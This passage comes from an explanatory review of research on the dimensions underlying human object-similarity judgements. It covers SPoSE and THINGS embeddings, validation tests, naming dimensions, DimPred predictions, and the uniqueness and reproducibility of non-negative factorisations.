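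The choices reveal the properties that people use to decide which of three objects differs most from the others. This is a narrower conclusion than MPI CBS's claim that 49 properties are enough to recognise almost any object. Zheng and colleagues point out that people know much more about each object than this decision requires. A property can be essential for telling a hammer from a mallet and still have no dimension, because random triplets almost never contain both.

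### The dimensions of a single object

Each object has only a few of these properties. In the 2019 fit, objects had a median of 14 non-zero loadings across the 49 dimensions and a minimum of 3, and many of these loadings were small. *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber's commentary on the 2020 study, reports that six to eleven dimensions per object were enough for 95 to 99 per cent of the model's performance. These dimensions differ between objects, so the collection still needs many more than eleven.

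MPI CBS uses a triplet of a koala, a doormat and a pretzel to illustrate how a few properties can settle a choice. The koala and the doormat are both fluffy, which would make the pretzel the odd one out, but the doormat and the pretzel are both flat, which would exclude the koala. Among the 66 dimensions, the koala would presumably have high loadings on "animal-related" and "fluffy or soft", the doormat on "fluffy or soft" and "thin or flat", and the pretzel on "food-related" and "thin or flat".

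The same article mentions that people could also choose the pretzel because it is the only one of the three they can eat. The sum of products cannot represent this reason. The koala and the doormat both have a food loading of zero, so the food column adds nothing to any of the three pairs, whatever the pretzel's loading is. The model can predict the choice only from something that the koala and the doormat share. If people often choose an object because it has a property that the other two lack, the model can fit those choices only indirectly.

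In Schmidt and colleagues' study of materials, a photograph of smoke loaded most highly on "cloudy", "bulbous", "white" and "grainy", and one of jade on "mineral", "green" and "gemstone". To test how many dimensions were needed, they set each photograph's smallest remaining loading to zero, predicted people's choices again, and repeated this until each photograph had one dimension left. Keeping five to nine dimensions per photograph, slightly fewer than for objects, preserved 95 to 99 per cent of the predictive performance.

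### Predicting categories, typicality and listed features

If the columns describe how people think about objects in general, they should also predict judgements from other tasks. The test closest to the original task used 48 objects that the model had never seen together, and predicted and measured similarities correlated at 0.90. According to Riesenhuber, the result of a test of this kind in the 2020 study came close to the limit set by disagreement between participants. Zheng and colleagues also ran three tests on data that other researchers had collected for other purposes.

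The researchers first tested whether an object's loadings could predict its category. They used 318 objects from 23 categories in a 1969 set of norms. For each object, they found the other object with the most similar loadings and predicted that the two belonged to the same category. This was correct for 269 of the 318 objects (84.6 per cent), whereas random guessing would be correct about 4 per cent of the time.

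The second test used typicality, or how good an example something is of its category. A robin is a more typical bird than a chicken. Zheng and colleagues combined several older sets of ratings and kept the nine categories with at least 25 objects. They averaged the loadings of each category's members and used an object's similarity to this average as its predicted typicality. The median correlation with the ratings was 0.55. Correlations were highest for weapons (0.69), vehicles (0.67), clothing (0.66), vegetables (0.62) and fruit (0.55). The correlations for furniture (0.43), body parts (0.42) and tools (0.34) were not statistically significant, and the correlation for animals was −0.14.

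As an example of what the dimensions can do, MPI CBS says they indicate whether a dog or a mussel is the more typical animal. The 2019 test's result for animals does not support that example. However, the test measured an object's similarity to the average animal across all 49 dimensions, and the loading on the animal dimension alone might track typicality better.

In the third test, the researchers tried to predict features that people had listed for objects, such as "is flat". They used the 100 most common features in the collection by Devereux and colleagues and the 413 objects with complete data. For each feature, they trained a simple statistical model on some of the objects to predict the feature from the loadings, then used it to score the other objects. They measured success as the probability that an object with the feature scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.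 The median over the 100 features was 0.897.

Word vectors again provide a comparison:

| Test | SPoSE (49 numbers) | Synset (50) | Synset (300) | NNSE (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, share correct | 0.846 | 0.713 | 0.846 | 0.786 |
| Typicality, median correlation | 0.545 | 0.418 | 0.520 | 0.555 |
| Listed features, median score | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.569 |

The 300-number synset vectors match SPoSE on categories and listed features and come close on typicality, so success on these tests does not show that people use SPoSE's 49 dimensions rather than others. The results do indicate that the 49 dimensions hold a lot of general knowledge about objects in a compact form, because synset vectors of about the same length do worse on every test. SPoSE's clearest advantage is in predicting features of appearance, such as "is pink", "is small", "is flat" and "is white". Zheng and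 colleagues suggest that such features strongly affect people's choices but are less prominent in text.

The researchers also reversed the third test by predicting each of the 49 columns from all the listed features, using the 496 objects in both collections. The features with the most weight describe the column. For one column, these were features such as "made of metal", and for another, "is red" and other visual features. The median correlation between a column and its prediction was 0.58, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in a typical column unexplained. This must be partly because the listed features do not record how strongly they apply to each object.

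The descriptions of some columns are hard to interpret. For one of the last seven columns, the twelve most useful features include being for birthdays, used in church, made of wood, round, heavy and smooth. Candles would explain the first two, and the column may represent a shape that candles share with other things. A list of features can't confirm this, which is one reason to show people the objects themselves.

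### Materials and the choice of what to sample

Like the makers of THINGS, Schmidt and colleagues began their study of materials with 8,671 concrete English nouns. They reduced these to 200 materials that a photograph can show, including algae, ebony, fleece and zinc, and found three close-up photographs of each. In all, 5,038 online workers compared the photographs.

The 36 dimensions are as varied as those for objects. Some are classes of material, such as metal, wood, fabric and paper. Others describe a material's appearance ("grainy", "green"), shape ("round", "thin") or behaviour ("viscous", "brittle", "malleable"). Several, including "crystalline", "spongy" and "hot", had not appeared in earlier research on how people see materials. Colour is more prominent than for objects. The researchers point out that people can tell water from wine by colour alone, whereas they recognise most objects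 mainly by shape.

The dimensions also performed well on tests other than predicting individual choices. For 60 of the photographs, the researchers collected two answers to every possible triplet, 205,320 in all, and the similarities from these answers correlated at 0.90 with the model's. They also trained a classifier on the loadings of two photographs of each material and tested it on the third. It picked the right material out of 200 in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance.

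The dimension with the fewest zeros is "mineral", on which almost every photograph has some loading. English has names for many minerals, such as granite, jade and amethyst, so the list of materials includes many of them. A dimension like this could look fundamental just because the researchers sampled it heavily, and the same objection applies to the THINGS dimensions.

To test this, Schmidt and colleagues first removed 18 per cent of the materials at random and fitted the model 50 more times. A triplet is lost if any of its three materials is missing, so this removed about 45 per cent of the training data. The average correlation between the original dimensions and their closest matches fell by only 0.07. The researchers then removed 36 metals and stones, the same number as before. The results were very similar, except that dimensions such as "metallic" and "golden, shiny" were affected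 slightly more. Having fewer minerals makes the mineral dimension less prominent but does not eliminate it.

This is good evidence that moderate changes in the mixture of items do little harm, but it does not show what happens when a whole domain is missing. The researchers left out food because they could not decide whether foods such as celery, soup and minced meat count as materials, and they expect that including it would have added more dimensions. The THINGS list also has gaps, such as places and human roles.

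A narrower set of objects can also reveal finer properties. *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing* (2023) extracted dimensions from judgements about manipulable objects alone. Participants labelled the dimensions consistently and could use them to categorise objects. A set of 49 or 66 dimensions therefore describes how people compare a broad range of everyday objects, and the set for kitchen utensils or birds would be different.

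### One photograph or none

Another objection is that the choices about THINGS are based on one photograph per concept. The three photographs of each material show roughly how much the choice of picture can matter. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, two photographs of the same material had an average similarity of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for photographs of different materials. For brick, straw and lava the figure was 0.97, so any photograph of these would have served equally well. For feathers and onyx it was only about 0.60, not far above the average for different materials. The choice of picture probably matters less for objects, whose identity depends less on colour and texture.

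Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, tested more directly what the photographs contribute by using words instead. They collected over 1.3 million odd-one-out choices about the names of 1,388 objects and obtained 50 dimensions, which accounted for 94 per cent of the variance that any model could explain. The similarities from words and from pictures correlated at 0.83. Many semantic dimensions appeared in both sets. The words also gave a few dimensions related to shape, but none for colour or texture.

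These results partly answer the objection, because most of the semantic dimensions appear without any photograph and so do not depend on which one the researchers chose. The dimensions for colour and texture need photographs, and an object's loading on them may reflect the particular photograph more than the object. This matters for comparisons with vision networks, since a network's response to a photograph also depends on the colours and textures in it.

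Researchers have also extended the dimensions to new photographs. Contier and colleagues trained CLIP, a neural network that matches images with captions, to predict the 66 loadings for each of 8,740 photographs of 720 objects. The new loadings predicted brain responses better than the original ones for all 66 dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues did something similar for 48 new photographs of materials, and the predicted similarities correlated at 0.79 with those people reported. Both results suggest that the dimensions describe properties that also apply to other photographs.

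### Pooled choices from one population

The dimensions come from the choices of online workers, mostly in the United States, and cover objects with names in American English. E and colleagues warn that dimensions derived from behaviour can carry social norms and biases, and cite "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)" as examples. Dimensions for food or roundness are less likely to be specific to one population, but that is a guess until researchers collect choices elsewhere. Riesenhuber expects the task to suit many different populations because it needs no words. Researchers could also use it to test whether children begin with a few of the dimensions and add others as they learn.

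Pooling the answers also hides differences between participants. If half of them grouped objects by colour and the other half by use, the fit would contain both kinds of dimension, although no single person used both. Hebart and colleagues expect that models of individual participants could reveal something new, and they recommend that future work focus on individual differences and on similarity within categories instead of collecting more choices of the same kind. They also recorded participants' ages, so others can examine how the dimensions change over a lifetime.

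### Do the properties add up?

SPoSE treats similarity as a sum over separate properties. In *Feature Ratings and Empirical Dimension-Specific Similarity Explain Distinct Aspects of Semantic Similarity*, Iordan, Ellis and colleagues (2018) tested the related assumption that ratings of single objects on a dimension predict how similar people find the objects on that dimension.

The study used short videos of ten animals: a bear, cat, deer, duck, parrot, seal, snake, tiger, turtle and whale. Of its twelve dimensions, six were relatively objective, such as size, speed and furriness, and six were subjective, such as cuteness, intelligence and humanness. One group of participants rated each animal on one dimension, such as size. A second group rated the overall similarity of all 45 pairs. A third group rated the similarity of each pair on one dimension, such as how similar two animals are in size.

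The researchers then predicted overall similarity in two ways. When they calculated the differences between the animals' ratings and gave each dimension its best weight, the twelve dimensions explained 42 per cent of the variance. When they used the similarities that people had reported for each dimension, the same twelve explained 94 per cent. The 42 per cent is weaker than it looks, because with twelve predictors and only 45 pairs, random numbers would explain about 27 per cent on average.

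Rating two animals separately evidently misses something that comparing them directly captures. Differences in furriness calculated from the separate ratings explained 19 per cent of the variance in overall similarity, while directly reported similarities in furriness explained 76 per cent. For size, the figures were 3 and 30 per cent.

The results for the subjective dimensions are harder to interpret. Ratings of how human each animal seems explained only 1 per cent of the variance in how similar people judged the animals to be in humanness. Yet those similarity judgements explained 86 per cent of the variance in overall similarity. People asked to compare a seal and a duck in humanness may not know how to answer and may instead report how similar the animals are overall. If so, the 94 per cent overstates how well similarity breaks down into separate dimensions.

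The objection affects SPoSE less than it affects models built on ratings. SPoSE uses only the comparisons, with no ratings of furriness. It also combines the loadings by counting shared properties rather than differences. A snake and a whale both lack fur, so a model based on differences counts them as perfectly similar in furriness, while in SPoSE the shared lack of fur adds nothing to their similarity. Iordan and colleagues found that pairs with high reported similarity on a dimension were more informative about overall similarity than pairs with low reported similarity. This fits somewhat better with a rule that counts shared properties than with one that treats all differences alike.

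There is also direct evidence that ratings can work when the dimensions come from similarity choices. *How the mind sees the world* reports that participants in the 2020 study rated objects on the model's dimensions after seeing only example pictures with high and low loadings, and that the researchers could use these ratings to predict how similar people would find pairs of the objects. Together with the 0.90 correlation for the 48 objects, this suggests that adding up properties approximates similarity well when the objects differ widely.

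Comparisons within a single category are less certain, and Iordan and colleagues studied only animals. When Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to the larger dataset, its match with similarity ratings within categories improved by only 0.04 on average. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the tasks and pictures used to collect those ratings. The rest could come from properties missing from the 66 dimensions, or from a way of comparing similar things that no fixed set of loadings can reproduce.

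## Naming a dimension and testing the name

A name such as "metallic or artificial" is a hypothesis about what a dimension represents. It can be wrong even when the dimension predicts choices well, because the predictions depend only on the dimension's numerical values. The names matter when researchers use them to count how many dimensions are about appearance and how many are about meaning.

### Collecting labels

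To name a dimension, researchers rank the photographs by loading, show a selection to several people, ask each person for a few words and combine the answers. Mahner and colleagues had 12 people label the dimensions of the VGG-16 network this way. For each dimension, they saw a grid of 30 photographs. The top row held the six with the highest loadings, and the four rows below held photographs from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles of the ranking. Each person could write up to five labels per dimension. The researchers displayed the six most frequent labels as a word cloud, with more frequent labels in larger type.

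The lower rows are there because the top images can suggest too narrow a name. Suppose the six images with the highest loadings in a column for metal show a saucepan, a ladle, a whisk, a grater, a kettle and a sieve. Someone who sees only these will probably write "kitchen", but a padlock, a trumpet and a coin from further down would rule that out. The ranking for VGG-16 contained 24,102 photographs, so the top six make up 0.02 per cent of it, and the second row comes from about 1,900 places down.

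Fixed percentiles work less well when a column is very sparse. In the 2019 fit to human choices, a typical column is above zero for roughly 29 per cent of the objects, so a row from the 32nd percentile would show objects without the property. This helps a rater see where the property ends, but not what weak cases look like. Choosing photographs by loading instead, for example at three quarters, half and a quarter of the maximum, would cover the range of any column.

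In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026), 38 participants saw only the 20 highest-scoring images for each dimension and gave three to five labels. The labels had to describe something visible in most or all of the images, consist of one to three concrete words, and complete the sentence "The images show…". The researchers then removed labels that seemed nonsensical or too general, such as "colorful images". Rules like these make labels easier to compare, but they would probably exclude "valuable", one of the THINGS dimensions, and they would remove the correct label for a dimension that was about colourfulness.

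In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, participants saw ten objects from each end of a dimension and described how the two groups differed. Some saw pictures and others saw words, so that the names would not depend on one format. The researchers also told them whether the dimension concerned vision, manipulation or function, which must have made them more likely to agree. Showing both ends suits dimensions on which both ends are meaningful. The low end of a non-negative dimension is the large group of objects with a loading of zero, which may have nothing in common.

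Counting identical labels understates how much people agree, because "sea", "ocean" and "water" count as three different answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. Mahner and colleagues had two experts judge whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. The experts agreed 90 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they gave each answer. If each had chosen "one concept" at random for 90 per cent of the dimensions, they would still have agreed at least 81 per cent of the time.

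Researchers also reuse names from one fit in another. Mahner and colleagues named the columns of their human embedding by matching each to the most similar of the 49 dimensions from 2020 and taking its label, using each label at most once. They had 68 columns, so at least 19 could not get a name this way. A reused name is less reliable when the two columns match less closely.

### Whether people can apply the dimensions

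*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that tested the 49 dimensions with people. In one, participants wrote labels for the dimensions. *How the mind sees the world* describes the labels for most dimensions as highly consistent, with "food-related" and "red" as examples. Consistent labels show that the displayed images share an obvious property, but not that this property determines the loadings, since people who see the same misleading selection of images will tend to write the same wrong word.

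Participants had a harder task in the other experiment, where they rated objects on the dimensions. If they had misunderstood a dimension, their ratings would have increased the predicted similarity of the wrong pairs. Since the ratings did predict similarity, Hebart and colleagues conclude that people can rate objects accurately on the dimensions.

Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity*, ran a large experiment of the same kind. After exclusions, 763 online participants rated 296 photographs, most of them on a single dimension, which gave about 19 ratings per photograph and dimension. They used a seven-point scale with an example picture at each point and the 2020 label above it, and they practised with feedback first. The researchers converted the ratings back into loadings and calculated the similarity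 of photographs *i* and *j* as the average probability that people would keep them together:

$$\hat{S}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k \neq i,j} p(i,j \mid i,j,k)$$

Here *k* runs over all the other photographs in a set of *n*, and *p* is the softmax probability that SPoSE uses. The researchers tested the result on two sets of 48 photographs, one with new pictures of objects in THINGS and one with objects not in THINGS. A separate group of 498 people made 63,440 usable odd-one-out choices about these sets, almost two for every possible triplet. Similarities from the ratings correlated with those from the choices at 0.80 for the first set and 0.84 for the second. SPoSE's fitted loadings had reached 0.90 in the 2019 test with 48 objects, so people's ratings recover most of what the columns contain.

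This result supports the names as a group more than any single name. Because all 49 dimensions contribute to each similarity, a few wrong names would hardly lower the correlation. Participants also had example pictures and feedback, so they could have learned a dimension even if its name was poor. Giving one group only the names and another only the pictures would show how much the names contribute.

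### Predicting loadings for new photographs

SPoSE cannot give loadings for a photograph that was not part of the odd-one-out task. Kaniuth and colleagues developed DimPred to predict them from the activations of a neural network. If $a_u$ is the activation of unit *u* for a photograph, the predicted loading on dimension *f* is

$$\hat{x}_f = \max\Bigl(0,\; b_f + \sum_u w_{fu}\,a_u\Bigr)$$

A regression on the 1,854 THINGS photographs with known loadings estimates the constants $b_f$ and $w_{fu}$ without changing the network. Each photograph can have up to 4,096 activations, more than there are photographs, so the regression penalises large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the sample.

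The researchers tried 53 networks. On THINGS photographs left out of the regression, the best single network gave similarities that correlated at 0.89 with SPoSE's, and averaging the predictions of the best eight raised this to 0.93. These figures measure how well DimPred reproduces SPoSE, and not people's own answers. The two sets of 48 photographs provide the more important test, because there the comparison is with people's choices:

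| Source of the loadings | New photographs of THINGS objects | Objects outside THINGS |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.804 | 0.838 |
| One network (a version of CLIP) | 0.811 | 0.848 |
| Eight networks | 0.861 | 0.898 |
| Human ratings and one network | 0.861 | 0.884 |
| Human ratings and eight networks | 0.878 | 0.900 |

Adding human ratings to the eight networks brought no statistically significant gain. Kaniuth and colleagues infer that the networks used largely the same information as people. The table also fits a weaker conclusion, because averaging human ratings with a single network did better than either alone, so their errors must have differed to some extent. Those differences could be random noise in the ratings, or people and the network could have judged the dimensions by partly different features.

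The method is limited in how well it captures similarity within a category. On five sets of photographs from a single category each (animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables), the correlation with people's similarity judgments never exceeded 0.54. Comparing the networks' raw activations, without any named dimensions, worked better in most cases. Kaniuth and colleagues attribute this to the training choices, which rarely involved comparing objects within a category. In a report published with the paper, an eLife reviewer suspected a more fundamental problem, since a few dozen dimensions mostly capture differences between categories.

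The reviewers also asked for noise ceilings, which are needed to tell how much a correlation of 0.86 could improve. They expected the method to do poorly on unusual stimuli such as line drawings. One asked whether the regression finds a human-like structure in the networks or imposes it, and suggested trying to predict shuffled or arbitrary dimensions. Kaniuth and colleagues replied that they had meant the method mainly as a resource rather than as evidence about how networks resemble people. They planned to add noise ceilings where possible and said they would consider a shuffling test.

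Predictions for new photographs partly answer the question about shuffling. The regression could fit loadings unrelated to the pictures during training, but it would then fail on new pictures. Because it succeeds, the networks must contain the information needed to predict the dimensions. But they also contain information that could predict many other dimensions, including some that people never use, so DimPred's success does not show that a network's own similarities depend on these 49.

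DimPred can also be used to check a dimension's name against the parts of a photograph. The researchers repeatedly covered random parts of the picture and recorded how the predicted loading changed, to map which regions affected it. If the "animal-related" prediction for a photograph of a cow fell mainly when the grass was hidden, the prediction would depend on the surroundings more than on the cow. In the published examples, the important regions fit the names. But the maps describe what the network responds to, and people may have grouped the same pictures for another reason.

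### Checks with word vectors, language models and separate ratings

Word vectors can help check whether a column is about meaning. The names of objects that load highly on a food dimension should have similar vectors, because texts use them in similar ways. Tomato, lipstick and fire engine could all load highly on a "red" dimension, but their vectors should be dissimilar. Low similarity could therefore indicate either a visual dimension or a column with no common property, and someone has to look at the pictures to decide. Mahner and colleagues used text vectors to check their experts' division into visual and semantic dimensions and found a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the division merely reflects the experts' expectations.

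Another way to check a dimension's meaning is to compare it with the 50 dimensions that Stoinski and colleagues derived from choices about object names. If a dimension derived from photographs closely matches one of them, it cannot be based only on how those particular photographs look. A missing match is weaker evidence, because the two fits may have divided the same properties differently.

Word vectors can also group labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "sea" and "ocean". They are less reliable at separating opposites, since words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors.

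Language models can help sort longer descriptions. *A Lexicon of Perceived Visual Complexity* collected people's descriptions of pairs of charts and used a language model and expert coding to reduce them to six dimensions, such as "Data Density and Clutter". A model could also propose a name directly from a column's top objects. If it receives only the objects' names, it will miss colours and textures that are visible only in the photographs. It will also write a fluent label for almost any list, including a random one, so the label needs a separate test. Researchers could give a model only the label, have it rank objects that were not used to write the label, and compare this ranking with the loadings. A model can do this for all 1,854 objects, which would be tedious for people. Good agreement would show that the label describes the column, but not that people had this property in mind when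 they chose.

The *THINGSplus* project provides human ratings for the same purpose. Participants rated the 1,854 THINGS concepts on real-world size and 11 other properties, including whether they are man-made, precious, natural, heavy, pleasant and able to move. They did so without reference to the SPoSE columns. If the name "valuable" fits a column, objects with high loadings on it should also have high preciousness ratings. The match need not be perfect, because loadings also depend on how much a property affects people's choices.

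### How a name can fail

Some columns combine two properties, like the early one for plants and the colour green. You can recognise such a column when people's labels fall into two groups and objects with only one of the properties still have clear loadings. In the plant and green column, a green bottle and a brown root would both have loadings well above zero. Calling the column "plants" would leave out colour's contribution to similarity.

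A column can also reflect just one of two properties that usually occur together. A column that depends only on wood will also seem to raters to be about brown. Naming it "wood or brown" does not show which property matters. Researchers can test this with objects that have only one of the properties, such as a white-painted wooden chair and a brown leather bag. If the chair has a high loading and the bag does not, the column is about wood. The opposite result would suggest colour, and high loadings for both would mean that the column combines the two. For a network, researchers can recolour a photograph and predict its loadings again, as Mahner and colleagues did for VGG-16. For people, researchers need to collect new odd-one-out choices about such objects. DimPred cannot replace these choices, because its network may rely on the wrong property. One eLife reviewer gave the example of a dimension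 for burning things, which a network might predict from colour alone.

A label may fit the images with the highest loadings on a dimension but few others. For example, one VGG-16 dimension seems to be about animals, but cages and mesh also have high loadings on it. To detect this problem, researchers can have people rate photographs from the dimension's whole range on the proposed property, then correlate the ratings with the loadings after leaving out the top 20 or so images. If the correlation disappears among the remaining images with non-zero loadings, the label describes only the top images.

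People can find a convincing name even for a column that reflects noise. Suppose ten unrelated properties each apply to a tenth of all objects. In a random set of six objects, the probability that at least three share one of these properties is about 15 per cent, and raters can think of far more than ten properties. Researchers can measure this tendency by mixing random sets of photographs in with the real ones. If people label the random sets almost as consistently, their agreement on the real sets is weak evidence that the columns are meaningful. Removing a column of noise should also not worsen predictions of choices left out of the fit, and such a column is unlikely to reappear when researchers repeat the fit from another random start.

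## How many dimensions there are and whether the same ones recur

We can learn about people from a dimension only if their choices determine it. Their choices may not determine it, either because a different table of loadings predicts exactly the same choices or because repeated fits produce different tables that predict the choices almost equally well. Published fits for the same 1,854 objects also have between 35 and 68 dimensions, so it is unclear whether there is a true number.

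### Rotating the axes

Suppose object A has loadings of (1, 0.5) on two dimensions and object B has (0.5, 1). Their similarity is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you draw the objects as arrows from the origin and turn both by the same angle, all four loadings change but the similarity does not, because it depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them. The same holds for any number of objects and dimensions. If *X* is the table of loadings and *Q* a rotation, then $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix, and

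$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = X\,QQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

The model calculates choice probabilities from the similarities alone, so no amount of odd-one-out data can tell *X* from *XQ*.

| Clockwise rotation | Object A | Object B | Similarity | Sum of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10° | (1.072, 0.319) | (0.666, 0.898) | 1 | 2.95 |
| 26.6° | (1.118, 0) | (0.894, 0.671) | 1 | 2.68 |
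| 40° | (1.087, −0.260) | (1.026, 0.445) | 1 | Not allowed |

Non-negativity excludes the rotation by 40 degrees but allows any angle up to 26.6 degrees in either direction. SPoSE's penalty on the sum of the loadings then favours the largest allowed rotation, because the original loadings have the highest sum. If the original loadings generated the choices, the penalty leads to the wrong axes. The original columns might stand for roundness and shininess, for example. After the rotation, one column is high for both objects and the other is above zero only for B. Raters might find a convincing but wrong name for each column.

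Rotating 26.6 degrees the other way gives A loadings of (0.671, 0.894) and B loadings of (0, 1.118). The loadings again sum to 2.68, but now B is the object with only one property. The penalty therefore doesn't determine which object has only one property.

With only two objects, a fit could reduce the sum further, to 2, by giving both (1, 0). People never compare an object with itself, so their choices don't directly fix the length of its arrow. In a large set, an object's similarities to the others also constrain the length of its arrow. For any number of objects, a column in which every object has the same loading adds the same amount to every pair, so it doesn't affect the choices. The penalty removes such a column, so a property that all the objects share equally, such as being a physical thing, cannot appear as a dimension.

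### When only one table fits

Mathematicians have studied this problem for non-negative matrix factorisation in general, which approximates a table by the product of two non-negative tables. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, note that non-negativity is typically not enough to make the result unique. Two results count as the same if they differ only in the order of the columns or, when the two tables in the product are different, in the columns' scale.

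The simplest sufficient condition is separability, which means that each dimension has at least one object with that property and no other. These pure objects lie on the axes, so any rotation that did more than reorder the axes would give at least one of them a negative loading. In the example above, neither object is pure, which is why both can rotate. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both tables as a strong requirement that most datasets do not meet.

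A weaker condition replaces pure objects with objects that are spread widely enough. Take all the points one can reach by adding up the objects' loadings in non-negative amounts. With *p* dimensions, this region must contain the round cone

$$\Bigl\{x : \sum_{f=1}^{p} x_f \;\ge\; \sqrt{p-1}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{f=1}^{p} x_f^2}\Bigr\}$$

In three dimensions, the non-negative region is like the corner of a room, and the round cone sits inside it, touching all three walls. If the objects spread beyond the cone on every side, the corner cannot rotate and still contain them all. The sufficiently scattered condition requires this spread, with a technical clause to exclude cases where the objects only just reach the cone's edge. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014) showed in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited* that a condition of this kind also guarantees uniqueness for factorisations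 of a similarity matrix. With two dimensions, the round cone fills the entire non-negative region, so pure objects are still necessary.

Gillis and Luce point out that the condition requires at least *p* − 1 zeros in every dimension. Having that many zeros does not guarantee it, as an example from Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, demonstrates. Six objects each have one loading of 1, one of 0 and one of intermediate size. The factorisation is unique when the intermediate loading is 0.1 or 0.3, but not when it is 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.5, replacing every loading *x* with 1 − *x* gives another solution:

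| Object | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| 5 | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0) |

Every pair of objects has the same similarity in both solutions. Objects 1 and 2, for instance, have a similarity of 1 in each. But a rater would name the first column after objects 1 and 2 in one solution and after objects 4 and 6 in the other. The loadings add up to 9 in both, so SPoSE's penalty is the same for both. The axes are less ambiguous when most objects have one strong property and only weak others.

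### Whether everyday objects meet the conditions

With 49 dimensions, each column needs at least 48 zeros, and a typical column in the 2019 fit to the THINGS objects has about 1,300. Separability fails, at least in the fitted table, because every object has three or more non-zero loadings. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2004) proved uniqueness for collections of images whose parts appear in all combinations without overlapping. Everyday objects don't come in all combinations, since no animal is also a piece of furniture.

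The scattered condition is more plausible. In simulations, Gillis and Luce found that random sparse tables met it more often with ten objects per dimension than with five, and THINGS has about 38 objects per dimension. But they placed the non-zero loadings at random, while the properties of real objects are often nested. Uniqueness fails whenever all the objects with non-zero loadings on one dimension also have non-zero loadings on another. For example, the 66 dimensions include one for food and one for desserts, and presumably everything with a dessert loading also has a food loading.

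For example, suppose apple and bread each have a food loading of 1 and a dessert loading of 0, and cake has 1 on both. Rotating the two columns by 10 degrees gives apple and bread loadings of 0.98 for food and 0.17 for dessert, and gives cake 0.81 and 1.16. All the similarities stay the same and no loading is negative, but apple and bread now count slightly as desserts. The penalty helps here because the rotation raises the sum of the loadings from 4 to 4.29, so SPoSE would keep the original columns. Whether the penalty recovers the right axes therefore depends on how the objects are distributed, which nobody knows before fitting the model.

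A factorization can also be partly unique. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* studies cases in which the data determine only some of the columns. For example, the data might determine the columns for metal and redness but leave those for food and dessert partly interchangeable.

Researchers could test a fitted table for uniqueness. The test can become extremely slow with more dimensions, but Gillis and Luce ran it for up to a few dozen dimensions and a few thousand objects, so a table of 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions is near the limit. Researchers would have to decide which very small loadings count as zero, because SPoSE's optimiser leaves many of them slightly above zero. If the table passed, no other non-negative table with 49 columns could produce exactly the same similarities. Laurberg and colleagues also proved that when a factorisation is unique, a small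 enough error in the data causes only a small error in the loadings. It is unclear whether the errors in similarities estimated from a few million noisy choices are small enough.

Whether a method can recover the underlying loadings depends on its fitting criterion as well as the data. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain this in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* and compare two methods for finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. One method has a uniqueness guarantee under mild conditions, and its topics correspond clearly to five news stories, including a car workers' strike and a basketball final. The other has no known uniqueness guarantee, and it scatters words about a White House scandal across several topics. Mixed columns in an object embedding would look similar, with some foods in one column and the rest spread over two others.

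### How closely repeated fits agree

Even if only one table fits best, the optimiser may not find it. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran SPoSE 11 more times on the same choices with the same settings, changing only the random start and the order of the trials. Each run produced between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, 38.75 dimensions, or about four fifths, could be matched between two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8, leaving about ten in each run with no close counterpart in the other.

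Muttenthaler and colleagues compared VICE with SPoSE over 20 random starts each. They matched every dimension in one run to the most similar dimension in each of the other runs, and defined reproducibility as the average share of dimensions whose match correlated above 0.8. They did this for the THINGS objects, 2,372 adjectives and 36 foods.

| Items | VICE dimensions | VICE reproducibility | SPoSE dimensions | SPoSE reproducibility |
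|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 44 | 87.0% | 52 | 81.3% |
| Adjectives | 21 | 76.8% | 22 | 71.6% |
| Foods | 5 | 87.4% | 16 | 62.9% |

VICE's advantage in reproducibility is statistically significant for objects and foods but not for adjectives. For objects, about 38 of VICE's 44 dimensions recur (87.0 per cent), compared with about 42 of SPoSE's 52 (81.3 per cent). VICE therefore finds slightly fewer reproducible dimensions, but it also keeps fewer that do not recur, about six instead of ten. This helps anyone who wants to interpret every dimension, but it doesn't show that VICE finds more of the properties people use.

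The measure is fairly lenient. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.8 share only 64 per cent of their variance, so their top images can differ. Several dimensions can also have the same best match. If one run has separate dimensions for plants and for green things and another has a single merged dimension, both separate dimensions might count as reproduced.

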